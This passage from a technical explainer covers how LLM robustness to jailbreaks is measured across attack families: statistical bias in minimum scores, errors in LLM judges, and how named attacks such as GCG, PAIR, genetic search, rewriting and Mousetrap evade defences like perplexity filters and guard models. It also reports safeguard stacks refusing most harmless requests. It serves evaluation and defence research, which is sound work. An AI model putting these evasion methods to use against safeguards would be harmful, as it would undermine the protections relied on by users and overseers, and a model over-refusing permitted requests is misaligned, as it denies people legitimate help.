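1. Pick a group at random, pick an example from it, and compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to one.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

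With η = 0.1, two groups that start with equal weights and keep losses of 2 and 0.1 would have weights of 87% and 13% after ten updates each. In practice, the extra weight lowers the first group's loss, and the weights stop shifting once another group's loss is just as high. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

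Their first results with group DRO were disappointing. The table gives accuracy on new Waterbirds images.

| Settings | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Under the usual settings, the network is large enough to fit its training images perfectly. The average and maximum group losses are then both close to zero, so the algorithm has no high-loss group to shift weight towards. The errors appear only on new images, because a network can memorise 56 pictures of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise others. This explanation fits CelebA best, where both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 points even under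 the usual settings.

Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried a penalty on large parameter values, 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds, and separately tried stopping after a single pass through the images. The network could no longer fit all the training data, so which group it fit worst depended on the training objective. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% under ordinary training, even on the training images, but stayed at 97.5% under group DRO. The last row of the table shows how little the average reflects such differences, with the two early-stopped models within a point of each other on average and 79 points apart on the worst group.

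A gap between training and test accuracy remained, and it was largest for the smallest group, at 15.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a tuned constant. This term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more weight than their training loss alone would. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

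A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. In a separate comparison with a wider search over settings, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0%, close to group DRO's 91.4%. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). The smallest group isn't always the hardest, and fixed weights don't adjust when another group falls behind.

### How researchers use the measure now

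Worst-group accuracy remains a standard measure. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the primary measure, alongside average accuracy, on benchmarks that include Waterbirds and CelebA. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies the same measure to models that handle both images and text. In one of its benchmarks, UrbanCars, both the background and an object next to the car are misleading clues.

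Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if the groups are labelled. Where there are no labels, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the accuracy on the worst class instead. This can miss a weak group. Most waterbirds appear over water, so a model can do well on waterbirds overall but badly on those over land. The paper also reports the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, and counts a small gap as a sign of robustness if the worst-group accuracy is high. That condition is needed because a model can narrow the gap just by getting worse on average.

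A group's score is an average over different kinds of example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority groups in its test data, such as the mix of bird species. A rival method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's method on the original data, but its score dropped by about 34.7% after the change. The score for an attack family can likewise hide weak spots within that family.

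Worst-group accuracy tends to be noisier than average accuracy. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 73.1 ± 7.1% on the worst Waterbirds group for one training method, with an average of 90.7 ± 0.7%. For ordinary training, the figures are 64.9 ± 1.5% and 90.7 ± 1.0%. With a spread of 7 points, the method's 8-point advantage on the worst group could be much larger or smaller in another experiment.

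### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Noise makes a minimum score uncertain. It also makes the score too low on average, because the lowest of several estimates is usually one that happened to fall below its true value.

Suppose a system resists each of k attack families at the same true rate p, and a tester runs n independent prompts per family. The measured rate for family j has mean p and standard deviation

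σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With enough prompts the measured rate is roughly normal, so it's about p + σZⱼ, where Z₁, …, Zₖ are independent standard normal variables. Every family has the same p and σ, so the lowest measured rate is about p + σ × min(Z₁, …, Zₖ). The expected value of that last minimum is a negative number that depends only on k. Call it −cₖ. Then

expected minimum ≈ p − cₖ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

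For ten families, c₁₀ is about 1.54. If the true rate is 0.9 in every family and the tester uses 50 prompts for each, σ is 0.042 and the expected minimum is 0.9 − 1.54 × 0.042 ≈ 0.835. With 500 prompts per family, the expected minimum is 0.879. The table gives the expected minimum for other numbers of families, all with a true rate of 0.9.

| Families (k) | cₖ | 50 prompts each | 500 prompts each |
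|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.876 | 0.892 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.851 | 0.884 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.835 | 0.879 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.821 | 0.875 |

A system with no weak family would thus seem to have one, and a tester who used more families would report a lower score for the same system. The normal approximation slightly understates the problem, because a rate near 100% has more room to fall than to rise. An exact binomial calculation for ten families and 50 prompts gives 0.831.

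Running every family on the same prompts reduces the bias in the minimum if it makes the measured rates tend to rise and fall together. If each pair of families has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would raise the expected minimum from 0.835 to 0.854.

On average, the lowest measured rate does not overstate the lowest true rate, even when the families differ in strength or their results are correlated. It is never above the measured rate of any family, so its expected value is never above the true rate of any family, including the weakest.

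The bias is larger when the families' true rates are closer together. The two invented defences from the first section are an example, assuming 50 independent prompts per family. Defence A, the narrow one, has a true rate of 20% in one family and at least 97% in the others, so the same family scores lowest almost every time and the expected minimum is still 20%. Defence B, the broad one, has true rates from 76% to 82%, so any of several families could score lowest, and its expected minimum is about 72%, 4 points below its true minimum.

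Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same kind of error in measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups of people. They simulated 5,000 people, split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and calculated six common measures, including the gap between the highest and lowest group results. All six overstated the true differences, even when there were none. The error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people. Lum and colleagues warn that a developer could wrongly conclude that a model treats languages less equally than age groups, just because there are more languages than age groups.

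### Correcting the minimum

The bias in the minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts per family, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. In the ten-family example, a tester would need about 2,100 prompts per family to bring the bias below one percentage point.

Families should also have equal numbers of prompts where possible. At a true rate of 90%, a family with 50 prompts has a standard deviation of 4.2 points and one with 200 has 2.1, so the smaller family is more likely to come out lowest by chance. When Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds test set, they put equal numbers of each type of bird on land and on water, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. They calculated the average by weighting each group by its share of the training images. The worst-group scores still had standard deviations of 1.1 to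 1.9 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the averages.

A tester can also check whether the families differ at all. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of the measured group rates equals, on average, the true variance plus the mean of the groups' sampling variances. Subtracting that mean gives an estimate of the true variance. In the ten-family example with 50 prompts each, noise alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a spread of that size is no evidence that the families differ.

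The correction can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected 95% intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, which would suggest that the model treated the groups differently, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some of the groups were tiny, and the oldest made up only 0.1% of the test data.

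Confidence intervals need an adjustment too. If a tester calculates an ordinary 95% interval for each of ten independent families, there's a 40% chance that at least one misses its true rate. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all ten contain their true rates 95% of the time. When all ten do, the true minimum lies between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. The simplest method gives each of the ten families a 99.5% interval, and it works even when the families' results are correlated. If the weakest of ten families resists 42 of 50 prompts, this method, with Wilson's formula for proportions, gives a range of 65.1% to 93.7% for the true minimum. If it resists 440 of 500, the range narrows to 83.3% to 91.5%.

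Bootstrapping, another common way to get an interval, increases the error in the minimum. The tester resamples the existing results many times and takes the minimum each time, which adds a second layer of noise to results that are already noisy. In the ten-family example with 50 prompts each, the resampled minimums would average about 0.81, further from the truth than the original 0.835. Lum and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals for the variance between 100 equally strong groups of 50 people. In 1,000 simulations, the 95% intervals never contained the true value, even after the sampling variance was subtracted. Correcting for both layers of noise raised coverage to 99.7%.

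Shrinkage moves each family's measured rate towards the mean of all the families. The fraction of the distance from the mean that remains is

true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

Suppose the measured rates have a mean of 90% and a variance of 0.0036, and half of this variance is sampling noise. A family measured at 80% would then move to 85%. Large real gaps mostly remain. For example, with 50 prompts per family, Defence A's weak family would move only from 20% to about 22%. But the method treats the families as a sample from one population with a typical spread, and an attack that exploits a new kind of weakness may not belong to that population. A tester who publishes shrunken rates should also publish the raw ones.

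The remedy that requires the least testing may be to retest the lowest family with new prompts. The second sample wasn't used to choose the family, so its result is an unbiased estimate of that family's rate. In the ten-family example it would average 90%, whichever family had come out lowest. The tester should report the second result alone, because pooling two equal samples would bring back half the bias, and taking the lower of the two results would bring back even more. If the first round picked the wrong family, however, the second result will be higher than the true minimum. Retesting the lowest two or three families makes that less likely, and at 500 new prompts per family, retesting three takes 1,500 prompts, compared with 5,000 for all ten.

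### Differences between repeated runs

The calculations so far treat the choice of prompts as the only source of randomness. But language models usually answer with some randomness, many attacks include random steps, and a language model judge can give different verdicts on the same response.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured these effects with four attacks, five open models and two judges. They ran each attack with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. In most configurations the success rates from different seeds were at most 20 points apart, but in one they were 50 points apart. That test had only ten prompts, so changing one result moved the rate by 10 points. The relative order of the configurations stayed the same. They advise averaging over at least three seeds.

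Randomness in the judge's verdicts mattered as much. Monteuuis and colleagues had the judge assess each attack prompt ten times, and compared the share of prompts that passed the first assessment with the share that passed all ten. Requiring all ten passes lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points across 11 configurations, including a fall from 96% to 80% for one attack. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's output. With more randomness, the share of a multi-turn attack's prompts that passed all ten assessments fell from 86% to 32%.

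Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates, and they recommend requiring more than five verdicts to agree. That requirement is too strict for a safety score. If the judge calls a response harmful nine times out of ten, ten verdicts will all be "harmful" only 35% of the time, so the rule would miss many real failures and raise the resistance rate. Averaging the verdicts reduces the noise without favouring either outcome.

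### A judge that errs on one family

More runs don't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish sampling variation from systematic mismeasurement and focus mainly on the second. A tester can apply their formula for a faulty judge, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), to each family separately.

Suppose ten families all have a true success rate of 10%, and the judge detects 95% of real successes in each. Its false positive rate is 2% for nine families and 20% for the tenth, perhaps because that attack produces garbled text which the judge misclassifies as harmful advice. The measured success rates are 11.3% for the nine and 27.5% for the tenth. The minimum-family score is then 72.5%, although the system resists 90% of attacks in every family. More prompts would make the tester more confident in the wrong number, and a retest with the same judge would repeat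 the error.

The low-resource language attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested look like a real case, since keyword matching counted nearly all of them as successes and a language-model judge counted almost none. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 final responses from the model Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these translations as successes because they contain no refusal phrase. Each request also went out in four languages, and a single response without a refusal phrase was enough for the attack to count as a success.

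A second judge might not have exposed the error. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences, which gave these attacks a success rate of 62.7%. They were the most successful of the eight attacks under both keyword matching and the classifier, but the least successful under the language-model judge, which ranked persuasion first at 52.7%. If the language-model judge is right, a developer who followed the other two would work on the wrong family. Nobody has validated that judge on these responses, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is mistaken.

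Judges can also miss a real weakness. The same classifier found no successes for an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, while the language-model judge found a success rate of 37.3%. If a judge recognises only 20% of the real successes in a family and has a false positive rate of 2%, a true success rate of 60% will be measured as 12.8%. The family's resistance rate would appear to be 87.2% instead of 40%, and another family would probably become the minimum.

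Small defects in a judge can also change a comparison between models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models against five attack families, with 50 prompts per family. A rule-based judge put the overall success rate at 16.8% for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A language-model judge gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The rule-based judge looked for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, but Llama 3.1 often used curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 responses it counted as successes were refusals. Removing those 49 would lower the model's rate to 21.2%.

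A family's score also depends on how success is defined. Disguised requests had the highest success rate, 62.3% over all seven models, according to Niloy and Rahaman's language-model judge. That figure includes responses with only partly harmful content, and the judge rated 7.1% fully harmful. Counting only fully harmful responses as successes would raise the family's resistance rate from 37.7% to 92.9%. Niloy and Rahaman call the 62.3% provisional because nobody has yet validated the judge against human labels and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

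Two audits suggest that errors of this kind are common. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven judges labelled the same responses, and their agreement was about 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest, at 0.095, for attacks that split a request into parts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. People had labelled only responses that another judge had already marked as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals and probably makes the judges look worse than they would on all responses.

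*A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that part of some attacks' success rate comes from the judge's mistakes. Attacks that make many attempts and keep the response that looks most harmful are especially prone to this, because each attempt is another chance for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Keyword matching counted all 50 as successes, and the language-model judge counted half. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%.

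The per-prompt worst case has a similar problem, since one false positive in any family fails the prompt. With ten families and a false positive rate of 2% in each, a system that resisted every attack would still fail about 18% of prompts if the errors were independent. Its minimum-family score would be about 98%, apart from sampling noise.

Wrong labels can distort worst-group accuracy, just as a faulty judge can distort a resistance rate. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled examples. If 5% of the labels in one test group were wrong, a perfect classifier would score 95% on that group and 100% on the others.

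*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. If the judge reports a 40% success rate and half its positive verdicts are wrong, the corrected rate is 20%. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. A tester who knows both error rates for a family can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

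α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the tenth family in the example, this gives (0.275 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.10, the true value. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a random sample of responses from that family, including some that the judge called safe. Estimates from another family can't be substituted. If the judge is barely better than chance on the family, TPR and FPR are nearly equal, and dividing by their difference magnifies any error in the estimates. The tester then has to replace the judge or have people label all of that family's responses.

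## Language-model defences that stop one kind of attack

Defence A, the invented example from the first section, resisted four attack families almost completely and the fifth hardly at all. Real defences are seldom that uneven, but some published results come close, and the clearest early ones date from 2024.

### Training against one attack

The GCG attack uses a model's internals to find a string of text to add to a request. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to resist GCG with a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which attacks the model throughout training.

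GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt for a model of this size, too long to start afresh at every step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 prompts. At each of 500 training steps they improved eight of these slightly against the current version of the model, and every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. Write P(t | x) for the probability that the model answers attack prompt x with a harmful opening t, and P(r | x) for the probability that it answers with a fixed refusal r. Training then reduced the sum of two losses, plus an ordinary loss on harmless conversations to keep the model useful:

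- away loss = −log(1 − P(t | x))
- toward loss = −log P(r | x)

The away loss falls as the harmful opening becomes less likely, and the toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. Every x in these formulas comes from GCG, so the training doesn't directly reward resistance to any other attack.

GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the finished R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13B version. Yet R2D2 came third on the average over all attacks, behind both Llama 2 models, so it must have done worse than they did against some of the other attacks.

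R2D2 is only partly a narrow defence. Compared with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without the extra training, it lowered the success rate of every attack tested. The gains were smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model writes the prompts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that broad robustness may require training on several diverse attacks.

### Filtering unnatural text

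The perplexity filter is narrower. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σᵢ log pᵢ)

A random string has higher perplexity than ordinary English. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold, which should catch the strings GCG produces.

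*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) tested this filter and two other defences on Vicuna-13B, using 100 harmful requests. The other defences were SmoothLLM, which compares the model's answers to several slightly altered copies of a prompt, and Erase-and-Check, which looks for harmful content after deleting parts of the prompt. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, a popular ready-made prompt, and a random search that starts from a prepared template. The table shows the results converted into resistance rates.

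| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Ready-made prompt | Random search | Family average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 31% | 10% | 11% | 18.0% | 10% |
| Perplexity filter | 97% | 31% | 10% | 12% | 37.5% | 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 96% | 45% | 27% | 32% | 50.0% | 27% |
| Erase-and-Check | 83% | 100% | 99% | 76% | 89.5% | 76% |

The perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3% and left PAIR's at 69%. It doubled the average robustness across attack families but left the minimum unchanged. A tester who used only GCG would have ranked the filter first and Erase-and-Check last, the reverse of their order on both the average and the minimum.

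Chao and colleagues describe the filter as effective only against GCG. That is accurate for Vicuna and nearly accurate for GPT-4, where PAIR's success rate fell from 34% to 30% and random search's from 78% to 70%. It is less accurate for GPT-3.5, where PAIR's rate fell from 71% to 17% and random search's from 93% to 61%. All these tests reused prompts found against the undefended models, and such fixed attack sets generally overstate robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence.

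*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 attacks against eight external defences, none of which stopped every attack. But even lightweight defences completely stopped the attacks that search for variations on a prompt written by a person, because the prompts they produce follow similar patterns. Those attacks include the one with the highest average success rate on undefended models, 85%. A tester who picks attack families by their strength against an undefended model could therefore miss the family that the defended model resists least. The result also depends on the defence. The random search attack in JailbreakBench also starts from a prepared template, but it was the most successful of the four attacks against Erase-and-Check.

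### Seven safeguards and two attack families

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) compared safeguards under attackers who knew which safeguard they faced. The study used the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with three independent attack runs on each, and its main target was the 7B version of Vicuna.

The two attack families were a genetic search, which recombines ready-made framing sentences, and a rewriting attack, in which a language model rewords the prompt after reading the target's reply. The table gives attack success rates for the undefended model and four of the seven safeguards.

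| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |

The guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. The aggregator takes a vote among the target model's answers to altered copies of the prompt, much as SmoothLLM does. The likelihood filter works like the perplexity filter, and the priming prompt is a standing instruction that encourages refusal. The three safeguards left out of the table made little difference against either attack family.

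The guard model stopped nearly all of the genetic search's attempts, but the rewriting attack got through about six times as often. The rewriting attack tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, while the genetic search tried 720, so a larger budget does not explain its higher success rate. Of the 300 attempts with each family, 55 got through only with the rewriting attack and 6 only with the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this difference to the wording, because the guard recognises the framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt but can classify a reworded request as harmless.

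Compared with the undefended model, the guard lowered the genetic search's success rate by 71 percentage points but the rewriting attack's by only 3. These figures may understate the guard's benefit, because searches against a safeguard started from prompts already produced by the search against the undefended model, and so involved more total effort.

The priming prompt, by contrast, did nothing against the genetic search but lowered the rewriting attack's success rate by two thirds. A developer who tested with only one of the two families could therefore choose either safeguard and discard the other, depending on which family they used. Across both families, the guard model still has the highest minimum of the seven, at 81%, and the aggregator is next with 35%. But the guard's minimum was 97% before the rewriting attack was added, and 81% probably still overstates its robustness because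 that attack had so little time to search.

The likelihood filter shows an extreme version of the 2024 result. It blocked every prompt containing a ready-made GCG-style string but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. A probe on the target model's internal activations blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but, on Vicuna, none of the fluent attack prompts.

On a second target, Llama 2 7B Chat, the same kind of probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts in one run. Without the probe, the model complied with only one of those 48 requests. A block rate can therefore overstate a safeguard's usefulness, because it includes attacks that would have failed anyway.

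Both targets are small models from 2023, and the comparison of the two families relies on Vicuna, which is easy to attack. Each family consists of one attack program limited to single-message attacks. The grading is also uncertain, because a second automated grader disagreed with the main one on 13% to 23% of sampled responses. This disagreement can't explain a drop from 74% to 3%, but the small differences between the weaker safeguards may not be real. The study gives good evidence that a guard model's measured strength can depend heavily on the attack family, but little evidence about how large the effect would be on a current commercial system.

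### One average over 22 attacks

AlcaTRAz, a defence from September 2026 (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, *AlcaTRAz*, 2026), inserts punctuation at chosen places in every prompt before it reaches the model. The idea is that jailbreaks often depend on exact wording or structure, while a model can still understand an ordinary question with some stray punctuation. Reš, Kaška and colleagues used an automated search to find a good insertion rule, then tested it on 33 open models with 22 attack types and plain requests. A judge scored each response from 0 (no answer to the harmful request) to 10 (a complete answer).

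The mean score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of responses scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Ordinary questions were barely affected, with a mean answer score of 8.35 instead of 8.62. The results by attack type vary much more:

| Attack type | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher-based ("cypher") | 9 | 2 |
| Context-based ("citation") | 9 | 3 |
| Random search | 10 | 8 |

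Random search was the worst case. The median fell for 21 of the 23 conditions, usually by about three points, and it fell most for cipher-based and context-based attacks.

Reš and colleagues point out that aggregate success rates depend on both the quality of the defence and the composition of the benchmark. Before any defence, the median was 4 or lower for plain requests and multilingual attacks and 10 for the two strongest attack types. A benchmark with more weak attacks would therefore give the same system a lower overall success rate. The change in the overall rate also depends on the benchmark, because a defence that works only on strong attacks can reduce the rate only slightly if the benchmark contains mostly weak ones.

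AlcaTRAz did worst against random search, an attack family it had trained on. The search for its rule used 230 prompts, made from ten harmful requests in plain form and under all 22 attack types, and the test used different requests but the same types. Reš and colleagues note that an attacker can redo the random search to allow for small changes in the input. That is a reason to expect worse results from an adaptive attacker, but it doesn't explain the median of 8, because they tested fixed prompts. The same judge guided the search for the rule and scored the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect how that judge scores.

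### One defence on two models

A defence can also work on one model and fail on another. Niloy and Rahaman used ten disguised requests and ten role-play prompts to test a defence that paraphrases each prompt before the model answers it. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B.

Successes on Mistral rose from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance. The fall on Llama, from 9 to 1, is larger, but the scores came from the rule-based judge that misclassified many Llama 3.1 refusals as successes, so some of the original nine may not have been real. Each model also wrote its own paraphrases, so the two tests used somewhat different defences, and Mistral's paraphrases may have kept more of the attack. Niloy and Rahaman treat the result as provisional and recommend testing a defence on the model that will use it. By contrast, a standing reminder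 to refuse harmful requests lowered the success rate by 40 points on both models in the same small test.

### Leaving one family out

None of these studies cleanly separates two reasons for a low score on a family: the defence never trained on it, or the family is hard for any defence. Leave-one-family-out testing can do this. For k families it has five steps:

1. Sort the attacks into families, putting close variants together, and fix the number of tries and the judge for each family.
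2. Measure the undefended system's resistance rate uⱼ against each family j.
3. Build the defence with all k families available, and measure its resistance rate sⱼ against each one on new prompts. This is the seen rate.
4. For each family j, build the defence again from the start without family j, and measure its resistance to that family on the same new prompts. This is the held-out rate hⱼ.
5. Calculate the gap sⱼ − hⱼ for each family.

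The gap measures how much of the resistance to a family depends on training on that family. Both scores in the subtraction are for the same family, so its general difficulty largely cancels out. Comparing trained and untrained families in a single test is simpler, but the model may resist the untrained families less just because they are stronger attacks.

The undefended rate makes it possible to calculate the share of the gain that carries over to an unseen family, (hⱼ − uⱼ) / (sⱼ − uⱼ). Here are three invented cases:

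| Family | Undefended | Seen | Held out | Gap | Gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 95% | 35% | 60 points | 20% |
| Y | 20% | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 93% |
| Z | 10% | 25% | 22% | 3 points | 80% |

The defence loses most of its gain against X when X is missing from training, so its protection there is narrow. Its resistance to Y is general. The gap is smallest for Z, but the defence is weak against Z whether or not Z was in training, much as AlcaTRAz is weak against random search. A small gap therefore counts in a defence's favour only if the held-out rate is also high. The lowest held-out rate is the closest this test comes to a minimum-family score for unfamiliar attacks.

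The result depends a good deal on how attacks are grouped in the first step. *HarmBench* includes three variants of GCG, and R2D2 had the lowest success rates of any model-level defence on all three. If a tester held out one variant and trained on the other two, the gap would probably be small and would be little evidence of how the defence handles PAIR. The developer also has to keep the held-out family out of every decision, including the choice of threshold and when to stop training, because a family is no longer held out once its results have been used to adjust the defence.

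The fourth step is hard to carry out for defences that don't involve training. The designer of a perplexity filter, for example, had unnatural strings in mind from the beginning and can't forget them. The practical alternative is for someone else to choose attack families that the designer hasn't seen.

The computation required is another obstacle, because the method needs k + 1 versions of the defence. With its published settings, AlcaTRAz's search needs about 1.2 million model responses. Its 22 attack types fall into seven families, so leaving out each family in turn would take about 7.3 million more. The gaps are also noisy: with 100 prompts and resistance rates near 80%, a gap has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points if the two measurements are independent.

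### Narrow defences as layers

The usual reply to these criticisms is that nobody has to rely on a single defence. A filter that stops only unnatural strings still blocks the attacks that use them, and other safeguards can deal with the rest. Reš and colleagues recommend AlcaTRAz as one layer among several.

The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same prompts. Suppose two layers examine the same prompts and let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

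p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 20% and p₂ = 30%, independent layers would let through 6% of attacks. A correlation of 0.5 raises that to about 15%, which is still lower than the rate for either layer alone.

Adding a narrow defence raises the minimum only if it works against the attack family that the other defences handle worst. In the JailbreakBench results for Vicuna, adding the perplexity filter to Erase-and-Check would raise resistance to GCG from 83% to at least 97%, assuming both block prompts. The minimum would stay at about 76%, which is the resistance to random search, because the filter hardly affects that attack. The guard model and the priming prompt look like a more useful pair, since each is strong against the attack family that the other is weak against.

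Tests of combined safeguards gave less encouraging results than such calculations. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards, none of which combined the guard with the priming prompt, and no pair did better than its stronger member. A stack of all the safeguards except the guard let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% expected from their separate results and 65% for the best of them alone. The full stack, including the guard, let through 2.3%, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone.

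The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 26% with only the guard and 8% with no safeguard. Of the 83 requests it refused, 23 were ones that no single safeguard had refused. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

Luo and Han reach a more favourable conclusion from 19 attacks and 15 defences. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. The conclusions may differ because Luo and Han measured usefulness first and dropped the combinations that damaged it most, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards chosen to compare different mechanisms. A developer considering a narrow defence can test the whole combination with and without it to see whether the lowest score for any attack family rises enough to justify the extra refusals.

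## Language models tested against many attack families

A language model's safety training can be as uneven across attacks as a defence added around the model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models against 30 published attacks, using the same set of harmful requests (AdvBench) and the same judge (GPT-4o).

AI agents rebuilt the attacks from the papers. One agent planned the program, another wrote it, and a third checked the code against the plan. Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack in the setting its paper used. Success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The collection therefore seems faithful overall, though any one attack may be weaker or stronger than the original.

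The table gives attack success rates over the 30 attacks for three of the ten models.

| Model | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was the most robust on average, and 15 of the attacks never worked against it. But Mousetrap, which hides the request behind steps that the model has to undo, succeeded 82% of the time, and an attack that presents the request as part of a crime report succeeded 51.1% of the time. Those two attacks account for nearly half of the mean attack success rate against the model.

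If each attack counts as its own family, the minimum-family scores are 18% for GPT-OSS-120B, 6% for GPT-5.1 and 0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-5.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo are then only 6 points apart, although their averages differ by 49 points. Six of the attacks always failed against GPT-5.1, while every attack succeeded at least half the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-5.1 is therefore a much harder target for an attacker who doesn't know which attack works best.

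The choice of attacks also matters. TAP and DeepInception, both from 2023, never succeeded against GPT-5.1, while a 2025 attack called JAIL-CON had a 94% success rate. JAIL-CON also succeeded every time against the open model Qwen3-14B but never against GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues argue that small or outdated collections of attacks miss such weaknesses. An attack that failed against GPT-5.1 might still work if adapted, because each attack ran with its paper's default settings, and most of those papers had tested GPT-4 or GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and several of the other models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are older.

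The average and the minimum ranked models differently in a smaller test by Niloy and Rahaman, who attacked seven open models. Llama 3 8B had the lowest overall attack success rate, 17.2%, but disguised requests succeeded against it 64% of the time, and it ranked fourth on the minimum. Gemma 2 9B ranked fourth on the overall rate, at 26.0%, but had the best minimum because no attack family succeeded against it more than 56% of the time. With 50 prompts per family, each family's rate has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the difference between 56% and 64% could be chance. The difference between Llama 3's overall rate and its rate on disguised requests is much too large to be chance.

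### How grouping changes the weakest family

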